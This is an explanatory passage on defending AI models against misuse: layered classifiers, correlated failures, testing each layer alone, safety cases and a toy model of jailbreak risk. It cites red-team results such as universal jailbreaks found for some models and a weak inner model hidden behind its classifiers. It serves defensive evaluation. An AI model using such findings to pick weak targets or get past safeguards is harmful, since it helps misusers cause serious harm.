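Anthropic's answer to imperfect classifiers is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose the pharmacy has three layers, and each misses 1% of attacks in a test. If the failures are independent, all three miss an attack with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

If one attack in 1,000 is of a kind that no layer's training covered, the same 1% miss rates can produce a very different total miss rate, as the table shows.

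| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | Missed by each layer | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar to every layer | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| All others, with independent failures | 99.9% | 0.9% | 7 in 10 million |
| All attacks together | 100% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |

The combined system's miss rate is a thousand times the product of the layers' individual miss rates, even though each layer's test result is unchanged. If all three layers missed exactly the same attacks, the combined miss rate would be 1%, and the second and third layers would add no protection.

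The pharmacy can check for this problem by recording how often the later layers miss attacks that the earlier ones also missed. If the failures were independent, the second layer would miss 1% of the attacks that get past the first. In the example it misses 11%, and the third layer misses 93% of those that get past the first two. Out of 10,000 test attacks, about 10 would get through all three layers, compared with 0.01 if failures were independent. A test of that size would therefore reveal the overlap in failures, if it included the unfamiliar kind of attack.

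An adaptive attacker will look for inputs that get past every layer. The effort needed to defeat the layers adds rather than multiplies, so if each of three layers takes ten hours to defeat, all three may take about thirty hours, not a thousand. Layering also increases false refusals unless the layers wrongly block the same answers. If each layer wrongly blocks 0.5% of good answers, the three together block between 0.5% and 1.5%.

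Layers can still add a lot of protection when they work differently, and FAR.AI's data offer some slight evidence of this. When Timm and colleagues sent harmful requests without any jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked 97% to 100% of those about biology before the model generated anything, but less than 3% in each of the other domains. Biology was also the only domain in which they found no universal jailbreak for Gemini, so a separate filter may have stopped the attacks. But a filter of this kind isn't the only effective defence, because GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every chemical attack even though its service blocked less than 3% of chemical requests before generation.

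A strong outer layer can also hide a weak inner one. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the versions of OpenAI's model with full safeguards refused every request in one set of biological misuse tasks. With the separate classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Tests of the complete system alone would have missed the fault, and any attack that got past the classifiers would have met almost no further resistance. Operators should therefore test each layer with the others turned off, as well as the whole system.

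### From attack cost to a claim about risk

Showing that a system is safe enough to release takes a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that a risk is acceptably low. A figure such as 7 hours or $14,200 is not enough by itself. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through an example for a hypothetical developer. The developer red-teams the safeguards to estimate how much effort it takes to evade them, then uses a quantitative model to estimate how many attackers that effort would deter and how much harm would remain. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release so that it can respond when attacks become easier.

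A much simpler calculation shows how attack cost, detection and patching speed interact. Suppose that N people a year would try to get dangerous dosing advice from the pharmacy's assistant. A share s of them would persist long enough to find a jailbreak, and the pharmacy would detect and block a share d of those in time. L times a year, a working jailbreak becomes public, and the pharmacy needs T days to patch it. If everyone who tries during those days succeeds, the expected number of successful attackers per year is roughly

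N × s × (1 − d) + L × (N / 365) × T

The table uses invented numbers, with N = 1,000 and L = 2.

| Situation | Persist (s) | Detected (d) | Days to patch (T) | Successful attackers per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 75% | 7 | 43 |
| Jailbreaks harder to find | 1% | 75% | 7 | 41 |
| Better detection | 2% | 90% | 7 | 40 |
| Faster patching | 2% | 75% | 1 | 10 |
| More persistent attackers | 10% | 75% | 7 | 63 |

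In this example, patching within a day helps far more than making jailbreaks harder to find, because most successful attackers use a method someone else discovered. Without public leaks, the total would be 5, and the difficulty of finding a jailbreak would matter most. To estimate the risk, the pharmacy would multiply these counts by the expected harm per success and subtract the harm the same people could do without the assistant.

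The calculation is weakest in its assumptions about attackers. Red-teamers can measure how long an attack takes them, but nobody has good data on how many people would try to misuse a model for a rare and terrible purpose, or how long they would persist. One well-funded group might also be able to do more damage than all other attackers combined. The estimate would then depend mainly on whether that group would be deterred, and a red team with a limited budget provides little evidence about that.

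Detection is hard to measure for a different reason, which is that the share of attempts detected, d, depends partly on attempts that nobody noticed. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). This is evidence that its monitoring catches some real misuse, but doesn't show what share it catches. A developer can estimate d by having testers pose as attackers without warning the monitoring team, though the result applies only to attackers who behave like the testers.

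Even a sound safety case for one model covers only that model's contribution to the risk. An attacker who fails to jailbreak Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, for which FAR.AI's software found universal jailbreaks at $58 each. The UK institute nevertheless argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models give governments and companies time to prepare. As a dangerous capability becomes cheaper to develop, it will eventually be available through models with weaker safeguards.
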